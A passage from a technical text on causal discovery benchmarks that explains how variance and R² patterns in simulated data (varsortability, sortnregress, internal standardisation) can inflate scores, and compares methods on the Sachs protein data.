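A shift test can only detect reliance on something that it changes. If the shifted and unshifted tables share a regularity that gives away the direction of the arrows, a predictor can use it throughout the test without losing accuracy. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, described a regularity of this kind in widely used generators: variables later in the causal order tend to have larger variances. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without cycles.)

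### One arrow and two variances

Let *A* cause *B* through $B = wA + N_B$, where the noise $N_B$ is independent of *A*. The variances of the two parts add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(N_B)$$

*B* therefore has the larger variance exactly when $(1-w^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(A) < \mathrm{Var}(N_B)$. If the weight *w* is 1 or more in size, the left side is zero or negative, so the condition always holds. In the hand-made model, where $x_2 = 2x_1 + \varepsilon_2$, the variance rises from 1 to 5. With a weight of 0.5 and both noise variances equal to 1, it rises from 1 to 1.25. *A* has the larger variance only if *w* is below 1 in size and $\mathrm{Var}(A)$ is sufficiently larger than $\mathrm{Var}(N_B)$. For example, with $w = 0.5$ and noise standard deviations of 2 for *A* and 0.5 for *B*, the variances are 4 and 1.25.

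Some methods turn this order directly into arrows. NOTEARS, for example, looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error. If ρ is the correlation between *A* and *B*, the total is $\mathrm{Var}(A) + (1-\rho^2)\mathrm{Var}(B)$ for $A \to B$ and $\mathrm{Var}(B) + (1-\rho^2)\mathrm{Var}(A)$ for $B \to A$. The first minus the second is

$$\rho^2\big(\mathrm{Var}(A) - \mathrm{Var}(B)\big),$$

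so for two correlated variables, least squares always points the arrow from the smaller variance to the larger one. In the hand-made model, the totals are 1 + 1 = 2 for the correct direction and 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 for the wrong one. If someone records $x_1$ in a unit ten times smaller, its values grow tenfold and the totals become 100 + 1 = 101 and 5 + 20 = 25. Least squares now picks the wrong direction, although only the unit has changed.

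### How variance builds up

The pattern gets stronger along longer paths because variance accumulates from one variable to the next. Common generators draw weights uniformly between 0.5 and 2 in size, with either sign, so the average squared weight is 1.75. In a chain with noise variances of 1, the average variances of successive variables are then 1, 2.75, 5.8, 11.2 and 20.6. Even if every weight is 0.8, the variances rise from 1 to 1.64, 2.05 and 2.31, although the steps become so small that unequal noise could easily reverse the order of two neighbours.

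To calculate how much an ancestor contributes to a variable's variance, one multiplies the weights along each path between them, adds the products, squares the sum and multiplies it by the ancestor's noise variance. Products with opposite signs can partly cancel, but Reisach and colleagues found that independently drawn weights rarely cancel enough to stop variance from increasing along the causal order. In simulated graphs with 30 variables and 60 arrows, the average variance increased in this way even when all the weights were below 1.

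To measure the pattern, they defined *varsortability*, the share of directed paths that run from a lower-variance to a higher-variance variable:

$$v = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\sum_{i\to j\,\in\,E^k} \mathrm{inc}\big(\mathrm{Var}(x_i), \mathrm{Var}(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\sum_{i\to j\,\in\,E^k} 1}$$

Here $E^k$ contains the pairs of variables joined by a directed path of length *k*, so a pair counts once even if several such paths join it. The function inc is 1 if the second variance is larger, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if the second is smaller. An overall value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, 0.5 means that variance is uninformative, and 0 means that the order is exactly reversed.

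As an example, let *A* cause *B* and *C*, and let *B* also cause *C*:

$$A = N_A, \qquad B = 0.5A + N_B, \qquad C = A + B + N_C$$

If the noise variances are 4, 1 and 1, then *A* has variance 4 and *B* has variance 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2. Substituting for *B* gives $C = 1.5A + N_B + N_C$, with variance 2.25 × 4 + 1 + 1 = 11.

| Path | Variances | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 4 to 2 | 0 |
| B → C | 2 to 11 | 1 |
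| A → C | 4 to 11 | 1 |
| A → B → C | 4 to 11 | 1 |

The varsortability is 3/4.

Simulated graphs usually have much higher varsortability. A weight drawn uniformly from ±(0.5, 2) exceeds 1 in size with probability (2 − 1)/(2 − 0.5) = 2/3, and the effect then has a larger variance than the cause whatever the noise, unless another path interferes. If the cause has no parents and the noise standard deviations are uniform between 0.5 and 2, variance orders the pair correctly with probability above 0.93. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in all of Reisach and colleagues' linear experiments.

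### A baseline that sorts and regresses

To find out how far variance alone could take a method, Reisach and colleagues wrote a short algorithm called *sortnregress*:

1. Compute the variance of every column and sort the variables from smallest to largest.
2. Regress each variable on all the variables before it, using ordinary least squares.
3. Repeat each regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Coefficients that were small in step 2 receive a heavier penalty, and a standard criterion that weighs fit against complexity sets its overall strength.
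4. Draw an arrow from every variable whose coefficient is not zero.

These steps don't test for independence or examine the shape of the noise. On the hand-made chain, the variances are 1, 5 and 51, so the order is correct and the regression finds $x_1 \to x_2$. It misses $x_2 \to x_3$ because the square of a variable that is symmetric around zero has no linear relationship with the variable. A nonlinear regression in steps 2 and 3 would fix this.

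Reisach and colleagues compared the baseline with NOTEARS and with GOLEM, a related method that maximises a Gaussian likelihood and has versions for equal and unequal noise variances. They simulated tables of 1,000 rows from Erdős–Rényi and scale-free graphs with 10, 30 or 50 variables. They ran every method on each raw table and on a standardised copy, in which all columns have variance 1 and varsortability is exactly 0.5.

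On raw data, NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM recovered the graphs very well, and sortnregress matched them. On standardised data, both did far worse, and sortnregress did only as well as the same regression with a random variable order. GOLEM's unequal-variance version, started from an empty graph, did badly on raw data and improved after standardisation, but still recovered neither the graph nor its Markov equivalence class.

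The methods' success on raw data was suspicious. Some of the tables had linear mechanisms and Gaussian noise with unequal variances, and such data normally determine only the equivalence class. A method that gets nearly all the directions right must be using other information, in this case the scale of the columns. On standardised data, NOTEARS and GOLEM did badly even when Reisach and colleagues scored only the equivalence class, so the missing directions don't fully explain their failure.

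The same pattern appears with nonlinear mechanisms. For tables generated with random smooth functions drawn from a Gaussian process, Reisach and colleagues used an even cruder method that draws an arrow from each variable to every other with a larger variance. The structural intervention distance (SID) suits this test because it penalises only errors in the order, not the extra arrows.

| Graph family | Arrows per variable | Varsortability | SID, variance order | SID, random order |
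|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 1 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 4 | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| Scale-free | 1 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| Scale-free | 4 | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

Variance sorting removes between 60 and 91 percent of the distance without fitting a single function.

### Does a good score come from the variance order?

That a simple baseline matches a method doesn't prove that the two work the same way. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute the claim that high varsortability explains the success of NOTEARS and GOLEM. One of their counterexamples has three variables, here renamed:

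$$P = N_P, \qquad Q = 0.5P + N_Q, \qquad R = P + 0.5Q + N_R$$

The noise variances are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the variances of *P*, *Q* and *R* are 0.5, 1.13 and 1.53, and varsortability is 1. The true graph has a total squared error of 2. Reversing the arrow between *Q* and *R* lowers the total to 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.92, so the wrong graph scores better under least squares, even though sorting by variance would give the right order. The two-variable result therefore does not hold in general for larger graphs.

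Ng and colleagues offer another explanation for the collapse on standardised data. Least squares is guaranteed to find the true graph if the noise variances are equal or nearly so. Standardising divides each noise variance by the variance of its variable, which makes the noise variances very unequal. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and an average degree of 4, the largest noise variance after standardising was about 2,079 times the smallest. A method that assumes equal noise variances would be expected to fail on such data, whether or not it had been relying on the order of the variables' variances.

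GOLEM's unequal-variance version shows that high varsortability is not enough to make a method succeed. On raw tables with a varsortability of 0.97 and a million rows, it made an average of 120 errors in recovering the equivalence class, compared with 50 for an empty graph and 1.6 for PC. However, Reisach and colleagues had predicted that this version would struggle because its first optimisation steps favour arrows into low-variance variables.

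The dispute is about how particular algorithms work. It doesn't affect the finding about the benchmarks, because sortnregress is designed to use variance, and it recovers the graphs from these tables that way.

A learned predictor is more likely to use the pattern than NOTEARS is, because its training rewards anything that predicts the graph under the generator. For example, reversing the linear Gaussian arrow from the hand-made model requires a weight of 0.4 and noise variances of 5 and 0.2. A generator with weights from ±(0.5, 2) and noise standard deviations uniform between 0.5 and 2 never produces any of these values, so a network fully trained on its raw tables should be certain of the forward direction. Other pairs remain ambiguous. Reversing an arrow with a weight of 1 and noise variances of 1.5 and 1 gives a weight of 0.6 and noise variances of 2.5 and 0.6. The generator can produce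 both versions, so the variances only make the forward direction more probable. Montagna and colleagues' networks, which received standardised columns, did no better than chance on linear Gaussian pairs. Standardising such a pair leaves only the correlation, which is the same in both directions.

### Why a shift test can miss it

Reisach and colleagues' own simulations show how little the pattern depends on the components that shift tests usually change. They measured varsortability for four kinds of graph with three noise models (Gaussian with equal variances, exponential and Gumbel) and linear mechanisms, and then for the same graphs with four nonlinear mechanisms. The averages for the three noise models are identical to two decimals in every row, so they share one column here:

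| Graph family, arrows per variable | Linear, any of the three noise models | Sum of one smooth curve per parent | Smooth function of all parents | Multi-index function | Random neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 2 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Scale-free, 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

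The linear graphs have 50 variables and the nonlinear ones 20. A multi-index function applies fixed curves to weighted sums of the parents.

Suppose a predictor orders the variables by variance and its score follows varsortability. In the linear column, a noise shift would not lower its score, and a graph shift would barely lower it. Changing the functional form from a sum of curves to a joint smooth function, and the graphs from the sparsest Erdős–Rényi graphs to scale-free ones, gives an interaction of 0.94 − 0.97 − 0.86 + 0.91 = +0.02. The drops in score would look additive, and a reader might conclude that the predictor had learned to handle each component separately. It would also pass a recombination test, because the variance order is available in the new combinations too.

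The pattern can also lead readers to misinterpret why a network loses accuracy. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with two arrows per variable, changing the mechanisms from sums of curves to neural networks lowers varsortability from 0.91 to 0.71, probably because functions with bounded outputs limit how much variance a parent can pass on. A predictor relying on variance would lose accuracy, and the loss would look like sensitivity to unfamiliar mechanisms. Multiplying the new functions' outputs by a constant might restore much of the score without making the functions any more familiar.

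In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) in effect ran a shift test of variance sorting. On graphs with 50 variables, its performance stayed stable when they made the graphs denser or changed the shape of the noise. DirectLiNGAM failed on the same tables once the noise was close to Gaussian. The performance of variance sorting changed only when they varied the sizes of the weights, which they did on chains of 20 variables. A researcher who had varied only density and noise would have rated variance sorting more robust than DirectLiNGAM.

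A benchmark for time series shows what happens when someone removes the pattern itself. Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, built a generator in which one component can change while the others stay fixed. DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, had an F1 of 0.99 with linear mechanisms, 0.99 with nonlinear ones and 0.98 when the linear coefficients drifted over time. Then they standardised the linear data:

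| Linear data | Varsortability | DYNOTEARS | sortnregress | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Standardised | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Changing the mechanism did not lower DYNOTEARS's F1, but rescaling the columns lowered it by 0.17. A random order already scores 0.79, because time settles the direction of all but the one to three arrows per graph that connect variables at the same moment. The method's apparent robustness to nonlinearity comes from the choice of nonlinear function, a signed square root, which always rises with its input. Replacing it with a sine lowered the F1 to 0.88.

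All the noise variances in this benchmark were 1, so Ng and colleagues' explanation could account for some of DYNOTEARS' drop in performance. It can't account for sortnregress's drop of 0.12, because that method makes no assumption about noise variances.

None of these experiments trained a network on raw tables, so they don't show how strongly learned predictors rely on variance when it is available. AVICI's 2022 tests avoid the problem because Lorch and colleagues standardised every column, and *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) notes that their published networks also learned from standardised data. Without standardisation, much of the variance pattern would have remained after the shifts, because the linear training weights were all between 1 and 3 in size and, if the two shifted ranges are equally likely, only about a sixth of the shifted weights are below 1.

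### Artifact or assumption?

Whether a predictor should use variance depends on the data it will be used on. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player, whose distance from the board affects how far the throw lands from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the player's distance (the cause) may well vary more than the throw's distance from the target (the effect). In the Sachs protein measurements, they found a varsortability of 0.57, close to chance. In their simulations, sortnregress did significantly better than a random order only when varsortability was above about 0.66.

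Other measured data have a strong variance order, though not always in the causal direction. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites an analysis by Lohse and Wahl of two time series with known causes, one from river flows and one from a laboratory device whose causal links the researcher controls. The two were at opposite extremes of varsortability, so a predictor that had learned to infer causal order from variance would do well on one and reverse the order on the other.

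Kugler and colleagues argue that one could treat a variance order as a legitimate assumption, like non-Gaussian noise, instead of an artifact that every benchmark should remove. That is reasonable in a field where the units are fixed and earlier studies support the assumption. But users need to know that the predictor makes this assumption, and they can't tell from a list of graph families, mechanisms and noise models.

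### Checks for a shift test

Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting the varsortability of simulated data, stating whether the methods received standardised columns, and including sortnregress or plain variance sorting as a baseline. In a shift test, varsortability matters for every cell, because differences in it between cells could explain differences in scores. It is also useful to run a random-order regression, because the gap between its score and that of sortnregress shows how much the variances contribute. Ferdous and Gani include both baselines by default, and Li and colleagues include a random-order regression in CausalArena.

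Standardising only the test tables is a poor way to check whether a learned predictor relies on variance. A network trained on raw tables was not trained on tables whose columns all have variance 1, so a drop in performance could come from losing the variance order or from the unfamiliar format. Training and testing a second network on standardised tables separates these two causes.

Another option is to rescale the columns at random during training, as the generator behind *FoundCause* does among other distortions. How much this hides the difference in variance depends on the range of the factors. If each column of the hand-made pair with variances 1 and 5 is multiplied by its own factor, drawn log-uniformly between 0.1 and 10, the effect still has the larger variance 66 percent of the time. Standardising the columns removes this information completely.

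Standardizing the data removes only the clues to the causal order that lie in the variances. Other clues can survive, including R²-sortability, which concerns how predictable each variable is from the rest. Some don't depend on the mechanisms or the noise. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, found one in the structure of the graphs, in both the Erdős–Rényi and scale-free families. Exchanging one family for the other would therefore not necessarily expose a predictor that had learned to use it.

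## Patterns that remain after the data are standardised

Standardising a column changes its variance but not its correlation with any other column, so any information the correlations contain about the causal order remains. Data from many simulators contain such information, because neighbouring variables tend to correlate more strongly the later they come in the causal order.

Take a chain $x_1 \to x_2 \to x_3$ with weights 1 and 2 and noise variances of 1:

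$$x_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad x_3 = 2x_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

The variances are 1, 2 and 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. In a chain, the size of the correlation between neighbours is the square root of the share of the effect's variance that the cause explains. This gives √(1/2) = 0.71 for the first pair and √(8/9) = 0.94 for the second. The larger second weight accounts for only part of the rise. With both weights equal to 1, the correlation would still rise from 0.71 to 0.82, because $x_2$ has a larger variance than $x_1$ and the same amount of noise therefore makes up a smaller share of the effect's variance.

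The correlations also depend on which way the arrows point. This table keeps a weight of 1 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a weight of 2 between $x_2$ and $x_3$, and shows all three graphs in the equivalence class:

| Graph | Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | Correlation of x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → x₂ → x₃ | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| x₁ ← x₂ → x₃ | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| x₁ ← x₂ ← x₃ | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The other two graphs can produce correlations of 0.71 and 0.94 only with different weights. With unit noise, the fork needs a weight of 2.83 on one arrow, and the reversed chain needs weights of 2.83 and 0.33. A generator that draws weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2 never produces 2.83 or 0.33. A network fully trained on its standardised tables should therefore assign probability 1 to the first chain, although linear Gaussian data normally determine only the equivalence class. Montagna and colleagues'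 two-variable tables could not show this effect, because each contains only one correlation.

### R²-sortability

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, measure the pattern with the coefficient of determination, the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can predict:

$$R^2_j = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat x_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

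Here $\hat x_j$ is the prediction of $x_j$ from a linear regression on all the other variables. The share of a variable's variance that its parents explain would be a more direct measure, but computing it requires the graph. R² can be computed from the data alone, and it is never smaller than the parents' share.

*R²-sortability* replaces the variance in the varsortability formula with R², so a value of 0.5 again means that the sorting is uninformative. In the first chain, the R² values are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.89. R² rises from $x_1$ to each of the other variables and falls slightly from $x_2$ to $x_3$, so R²-sortability is 2/3. The middle variable has the highest R² because both of its neighbours help to predict it.

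The weights largely determine how strong the pattern becomes. Each step along a chain multiplies the inherited variance by the squared weight. Reisach and colleagues prove that if the average of ln|*w*| is positive and the noise standard deviations come from a bounded range, the variance grows without limit and the R² of the last variable tends to 1 as the chain gets longer. For weights between 0.5 and 2 in size the average is 0.16, so these common settings meet the condition. For weights between 0.1 and 0.5 it is −1.29, which does not meet it.

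AVICI's linear training weights have magnitudes between 1 and 3, and the average natural logarithm of these magnitudes is 0.65. For the two shifted ranges in its 2022 tests, the averages are 0.16 and 1.08. All three are positive, so the weights still met the theorem's condition after the mechanism shift, although the theorem does not cover the shifted noise.

Tests under other common shifts can also fail to detect reliance on this pattern. In Reisach and colleagues' simulations, R²-sortability averaged about 0.8 and did not visibly depend on the shape of the noise. It fell to about 0.65 when the noise standard deviations came from an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. In scale-free graphs with 50 variables, it was close to 1 at every setting. A predictor that sorted variables by R² would therefore lose little accuracy if the noise shape changed, and might become more accurate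 if the graphs changed from Erdős–Rényi to scale-free.

### Sorting by R² as a baseline

Reisach and colleagues tested how useful the pattern is by replacing variance with R² in sortnregress. Their *R²-SortnRegress* regresses each variable on all the others to find its R², and otherwise works the same way. Rescaling a column does not change the order of the variables.

The baseline was tested on standardised data from 1,000 graphs with 20 variables and 40 edges, half Erdős–Rényi and half scale-free. The noise was Gaussian with unequal variances. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the baseline beat a random order whenever R²-sortability was above 0.5. When R²-sortability was near 1, its structural intervention distance was better than PC's and at least as good as that of a fast version of GES. On scale-free graphs, it beat both for all but the lowest values of R²-sortability. The comparison favoured PC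 and GES, because any edge they left undirected was given its correct direction if it was in the true graph.

The pattern may also exist outside simulators. On the Sachs protein data, R²-sortability is 0.82, but sorting by R² helped little. Over 30 resampled datasets, the baseline's average intervention distance was 48.1, compared with 52.6 for a random order and 43.7 for PC. An empty graph scores 53. One dataset with 11 variables is weak evidence about real data in general, and Reisach and colleagues call the pattern's prevalence in real data an open question.

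### Standardising inside the generator

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* proposes a change to the generator itself. Instead of simulating the whole table and rescaling it afterwards, the *internally standardised* model rescales each variable before its children use it:

1. Put the variables in causal order.
2. Compute the next variable from its standardised parents and its own noise, $x_j = f_j(\tilde x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}) + \varepsilon_j$.
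3. Subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation to get $\tilde x_j$.
4. Pass $\tilde x_j$ on to its children, and return only the standardised variables at the end.

When no formula gives the mean and standard deviation, the generator estimates them from the simulated rows. Under an intervention, it keeps the scaling constants from the undisturbed data, because recomputing them would erase part of the intervention's effect.

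In the example chain, $x_2$ has a variance of 2 and is divided by its standard deviation, 1.41, before it enters the equation for $x_3$. Then $x_3$ has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, and the two correlations are √(1/2) = 0.71 and √(4/5) = 0.89. Reversing the chain or using the fork gives the same correlations, because each one now depends only on the weight of its own edge.

All three graphs have the same R² values of 0.50, 0.83 and 0.80. R²-sortability is 2/3 for the chain that starts at $x_1$ and 1/3 for the one that starts at $x_3$, an average of 1/2. With ordinary standardisation, R²-sortability is 2/3 for both chains, so R² favours the correct direction in both cases.

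Internal standardising also limits how much of a variable's variance its parents can explain. In a linear model where every noise variance is $\sigma^2$, no variable has more than $m$ parents and no weight is larger than $w$ in size, that share is at most

$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{m^2w^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With unit noise and weights of at most 2, the limit on the explained share of variance is 0.80 for one parent, 0.94 for two and 0.985 for four. In an ordinary chain whose weights are all 2, the explained share rises from 0.80 for the second variable to 0.95, 0.99 and 0.997 for the next three. In an internally standardised chain it stays at 0.80. The limit is close to 1 for variables with many parents, so internal standardising still allows very strong relationships and only stops them from getting stronger with depth.

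### What the correlations identify

The paper also proves how much an analyst who knows the weights can learn from the correlations. Both results apply to linear models with equal noise variances on *forests*, which are graphs with no loops even if one ignores the arrows' directions.

If the data are standardised in the ordinary way and all weights are above 1 in absolute value, an analyst who knows the equivalence class can orient all but at most one edge in each connected group of undirected edges. Such a group has a single root, and the correlations get stronger along every path away from it. The edge with the weakest correlation must therefore touch the root, and every other edge points away from that edge. In a chain of ten variables, the equivalence class contains ten graphs, and this rule leaves at most two.

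The rule can point to the wrong end of a chain if the weights don't meet the condition. This happens with weights of 2 and 0.5, which give correlations of 0.89 and 0.75.

With internal standardising and Gaussian noise, the same knowledge does not help if the graph has no loops, because every graph in the equivalence class can produce the same distribution with the same noise variances and the same weights on corresponding edges. The paper gives a three-variable counterexample to show that this result does not extend to graphs with loops. Most graphs in causal discovery benchmarks contain loops, so some information about direction can remain in their data.

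A learned predictor can infer the range of the weights from thousands of training examples, whereas PC has no access to it.

### The AVICI retest

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, co-written by four of AVICI's five developers, tested whether the public AVICI checkpoints depend on the pattern. The checkpoints were trained on tables standardised in the ordinary way. The linear checkpoint was tested on linear tables and the nonlinear one on tables with random smooth functions. The graphs were Erdős–Rényi with 20 or 100 variables, and each setting had 20 tables of 1,000 rows.

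AVICI and R²-SortnRegress both had lower F1 scores on internally standardised tables than on ordinary ones. The team concluded only that AVICI may be exploiting the correlation pattern in its training data. A further test on linear tables supports this reading. With weights between 0.3 and 0.8, which produce a weaker pattern, AVICI did about equally well on both kinds of table. With larger weights, ranging above 1, it did significantly better on the ordinary tables.

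However, the internally standardised tables are also a distribution shift. Their correlations and noise levels differ from those in AVICI's training data, so a network that had never used the causal-order pattern might still lose accuracy. The tables could also simply be harder. Results for other algorithms help to assess this second possibility. These are median F1 scores on the linear tables with 100 variables that the team used for tuning:

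| Method | Weights 0.5–2, ordinary | Weights 0.5–2, internal | Weights 0.3–0.8, ordinary | Weights 0.3–0.8, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| NOTEARS | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GOLEM, unequal variances | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| CAM | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

CAM searches over causal orders and fits smooth curves. With the larger weights, all four methods did much better on the internally standardised tables, although AVICI did worse on them, so these tables are evidently not harder in every respect. Ordinary standardising leaves some variables with almost no noise of their own, and many algorithms work poorly when relationships are nearly deterministic.

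One experiment isolates this effect for NOTEARS. The team built raw tables that kept the original variances, and therefore their order, but had the much more unequal noise variances that ordinary standardising produces. The median F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.72 on these tables and to 0.47 on fully standardised ones. The unequal noise variances that Ng and colleagues blamed therefore account for about half of the total fall.

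Internally standardised tables can be easier for PC but harder for a predictor trained on data from the generator, so the improvement in the other methods does not settle the question for AVICI. Ordinary standardising gives such a predictor extra information about direction, much of which internal standardising removes. Even an ideal network trained on internally standardised tables might therefore score lower than AVICI did on ordinary ones. PC never used the extra information, so its score does not measure how much the attainable score fell. Measuring that would require an AVICI network trained on internally standardised data, which the study did not include.

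### The onion method

Andrews and Kummerfeld (2024), in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery*, draw a correlation matrix uniformly from all those consistent with a given graph's conditional independences, then calculate the weights and noise variances it implies. This means they don't have to choose a weight distribution. Their generator adapts the onion method, which builds the matrix one variable at a time.

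The method has no settings beyond those for the graph, so researchers cannot pick values that favour their own algorithm. It can also produce every possible correlation matrix. Andrews and Kummerfeld acknowledge that the resulting models may not resemble real systems such as brains or climates.

Under a uniform distribution over matrices, a variable's average explained share depends on its position in the causal order. The sampling formula implies that in a graph with 20 variables, a variable with one parent has an average explained share of about 5 percent if it comes second in the order and 33 percent if it comes last.

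*Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* reports that data from the onion method are mildly R²-sortable on sparse graphs and mildly sortable in reverse on dense ones. It also reports a strong reverse variance order, which is puzzling because the method generates correlation matrices, in which every variable has variance 1. The variance order presumably came from the implementation or a later step, and standardising the columns would remove it.

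### Which patterns should a simulator have?

The same paper reports reverse patterns in other generators designed to remove the original patterns. One such generator fixes the parents' share of the variance at one half. Its data have no variance order, but their reverse R²-sortability is as strong as the original pattern in ordinary simulators. Reisach and colleagues had already found a four-variable example of this kind, in which R² falls from 0.59 to 0.50 along the causal order.

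Internal standardising also produces a mild reverse pattern that gets stronger in denser graphs. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* describes R²-sortability as close to 0.5 even for its denser graphs, so the two papers differ on whether the remaining pattern matters.

A mild reverse pattern may be normal, because variables with many children tend to be more predictable than variables with many parents. Suppose a root with variance 1 has *c* children, each equal to the root plus independent noise of variance 1. Each child is a separate noisy measurement of the root, and together they predict it with an R² of *c*/(*c* + 1), which is 0.5 for one child and 0.9 for nine. A variable with many parents and no children doesn't become more predictable in this way, because its parents carry no information about its own noise. If noise makes up half of its variance, its R² is 0.5 however many parents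 it has.

*Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* argues that researchers should first decide which patterns a plausible system would have, and then design the generator to match. On this view, an R²-sortability of exactly 0.5 is the wrong target. A plausible system would not have variances that grow with the number of ancestors, because that number depends on which variables the scientist chose to include. In a chain with unit weights and unit noise, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. If a scientist leaves out the first variable, the second becomes a root, but its variance is still 2.

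The paper's generator must meet three conditions. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. The distribution of a variable's weights and noise depends only on its number of parents, apart from a common scaling factor. The ratio of one parent's contribution to the noise can take any positive value.

To meet them, the generator draws the weights of a variable with *d* parents as a random point inside a *d*-dimensional ball of radius 1. If the point is at distance *r* from the centre, the noise variance is 1 − *r*². A final rescaling corrects for correlations among the parents. Independent parents explain on average *d*/(*d* + 2) of the variable's variance, which is one third for one parent and one half for two. The onion method gives these shares only to the last variable in the order.

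This generator and the internally standardised one produce data with similar R²-sortability, but algorithms rank differently on the two. BOSS, another method that searches over causal orders, did notably worse on the unitless data, while NOTEARS did slightly worse and PC slightly better. The paper cites this as a reason not to remove artifacts one at a time, since features that no sortability score measures also affect the results. For example, internal standardisation with weights between 0.5 and 2 and unit noise never produces a very weak arrow.

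The argument for a mild reverse pattern is still theoretical, and the Sachs value of 0.82 is in the opposite direction. The paper's extension to time series also produces data that are slightly R²-sortable, not reverse-sortable. No single scaling rule is therefore a neutral default.

### The scaling rule as a fourth factor

The scaling rule can be another factor in a shift test, alongside the graph family, the mechanism and the noise model. Including two scaling rules would double the full factorial design from 8 cells to 16, but the extra cells are useful because the factors interact. In the table of F1 scores, internal standardising raises PC's score by 0.22 with the larger weights but by only 0.01 with the smaller ones, so a test with only small weights would have shown almost no effect of the scaling rule.

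The most useful addition for learned predictors would be to train one network under each rule and test each network on both kinds of table. This would provide the performance ceiling that the AVICI retest lacks.

Internal standardising flattens the correlation pattern, but it also makes the arrows weaker on average. A second comparison could separate the effect of the pattern from that of signal strength by adjusting the weights so that parents explain the same average share of the variance under both rules.

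## From simulated data to measured data: gene and protein networks

A predictor that passes a shift test has been shown to work on data from a second simulator, but scientists need it to work on measured data. Most papers check this on the protein data that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005, which record the amounts of 11 signalling proteins in individual human immune cells. They score the predictions against a consensus graph based on biological knowledge.

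### One set of proteins, several answer keys

Two scores "on Sachs" may come from different rows and different graphs:

| Source | Rows | Arrows in the reference graph |
|---|---|---|
| Lorch and colleagues | 5,846 | 17 |
| Deng and colleagues | 853 | 19 |
| *DAG-FM* | 7,466 | 20 |

Of the three counts, only 17 is published, and the other two follow from the published scores. For example, the accuracy, F1 and AUROC that Deng and colleagues report for PC fit a graph with 19 arrows, of which PC finds 8.

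The larger versions include cells in which the experimenters activated or inhibited a protein with a reagent. In Lorch and colleagues' version, 4,091 of the 5,846 rows come from such interventions, on five proteins. If a method pools all the rows without knowing which reagent each cell received, the reagent acts as a hidden common cause, because it affects several proteins, directly or through others.

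Lorch and colleagues also list doubts about the reference graph. Some experts dispute its arrows, the reagents may affect more than their intended targets, and unmeasured proteins may influence the measured ones. The system may also contain feedback. If one protein activates another that in turn suppresses the first, an acyclic graph can show only one of these effects. Researchers still disagree about how much this matters, and *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (2026) describes the pathways as well established.

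Errors in the reference graph limit the score that a correct method can get. Suppose that 3 of the reference graph's 19 arrows don't exist and that it misses 3 that do. A method that found the true graph would then get an F1 of only 0.84, and a method that reproduced the biologists' mistakes could score higher.

### Do simulated scores predict the protein score?

In Deng and colleagues' synthetic tests, the public AVICI checkpoint's AUROC ranged from 75.6 on linear tables to 97.8 on Fourier ones. On the protein data it scores 62.3, lower than PC, which scores 67.1 there and about 60 on every kind of synthetic table. Deng and colleagues conclude that strong synthetic performance doesn't guarantee success on real data, and that networks like AVICI overfit to artifacts of their simulators.

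The full comparison includes RESIT and SCORE, which assume additive noise as NoGAM does, and data from the gene simulator SynTReN:

| Method | Average of the three synthetic sets | Sachs | SynTReN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 60.6 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| GES | 64.9 | 61.8 | 36.8 |
| NOTEARS | 71.6 | 61.8 | 49.8 |
| RESIT | 52.7 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| SCORE | 79.4 | 64.9 | 41.0 |
| NoGAM | 79.7 | 64.9 | 41.0 |
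| AVICI, public checkpoint | 85.0 | 62.3 | 65.4 |
| Test-time training, random start | 83.4 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| Test-time training, NOTEARS start | 87.0 | 78.9 | 80.1 |

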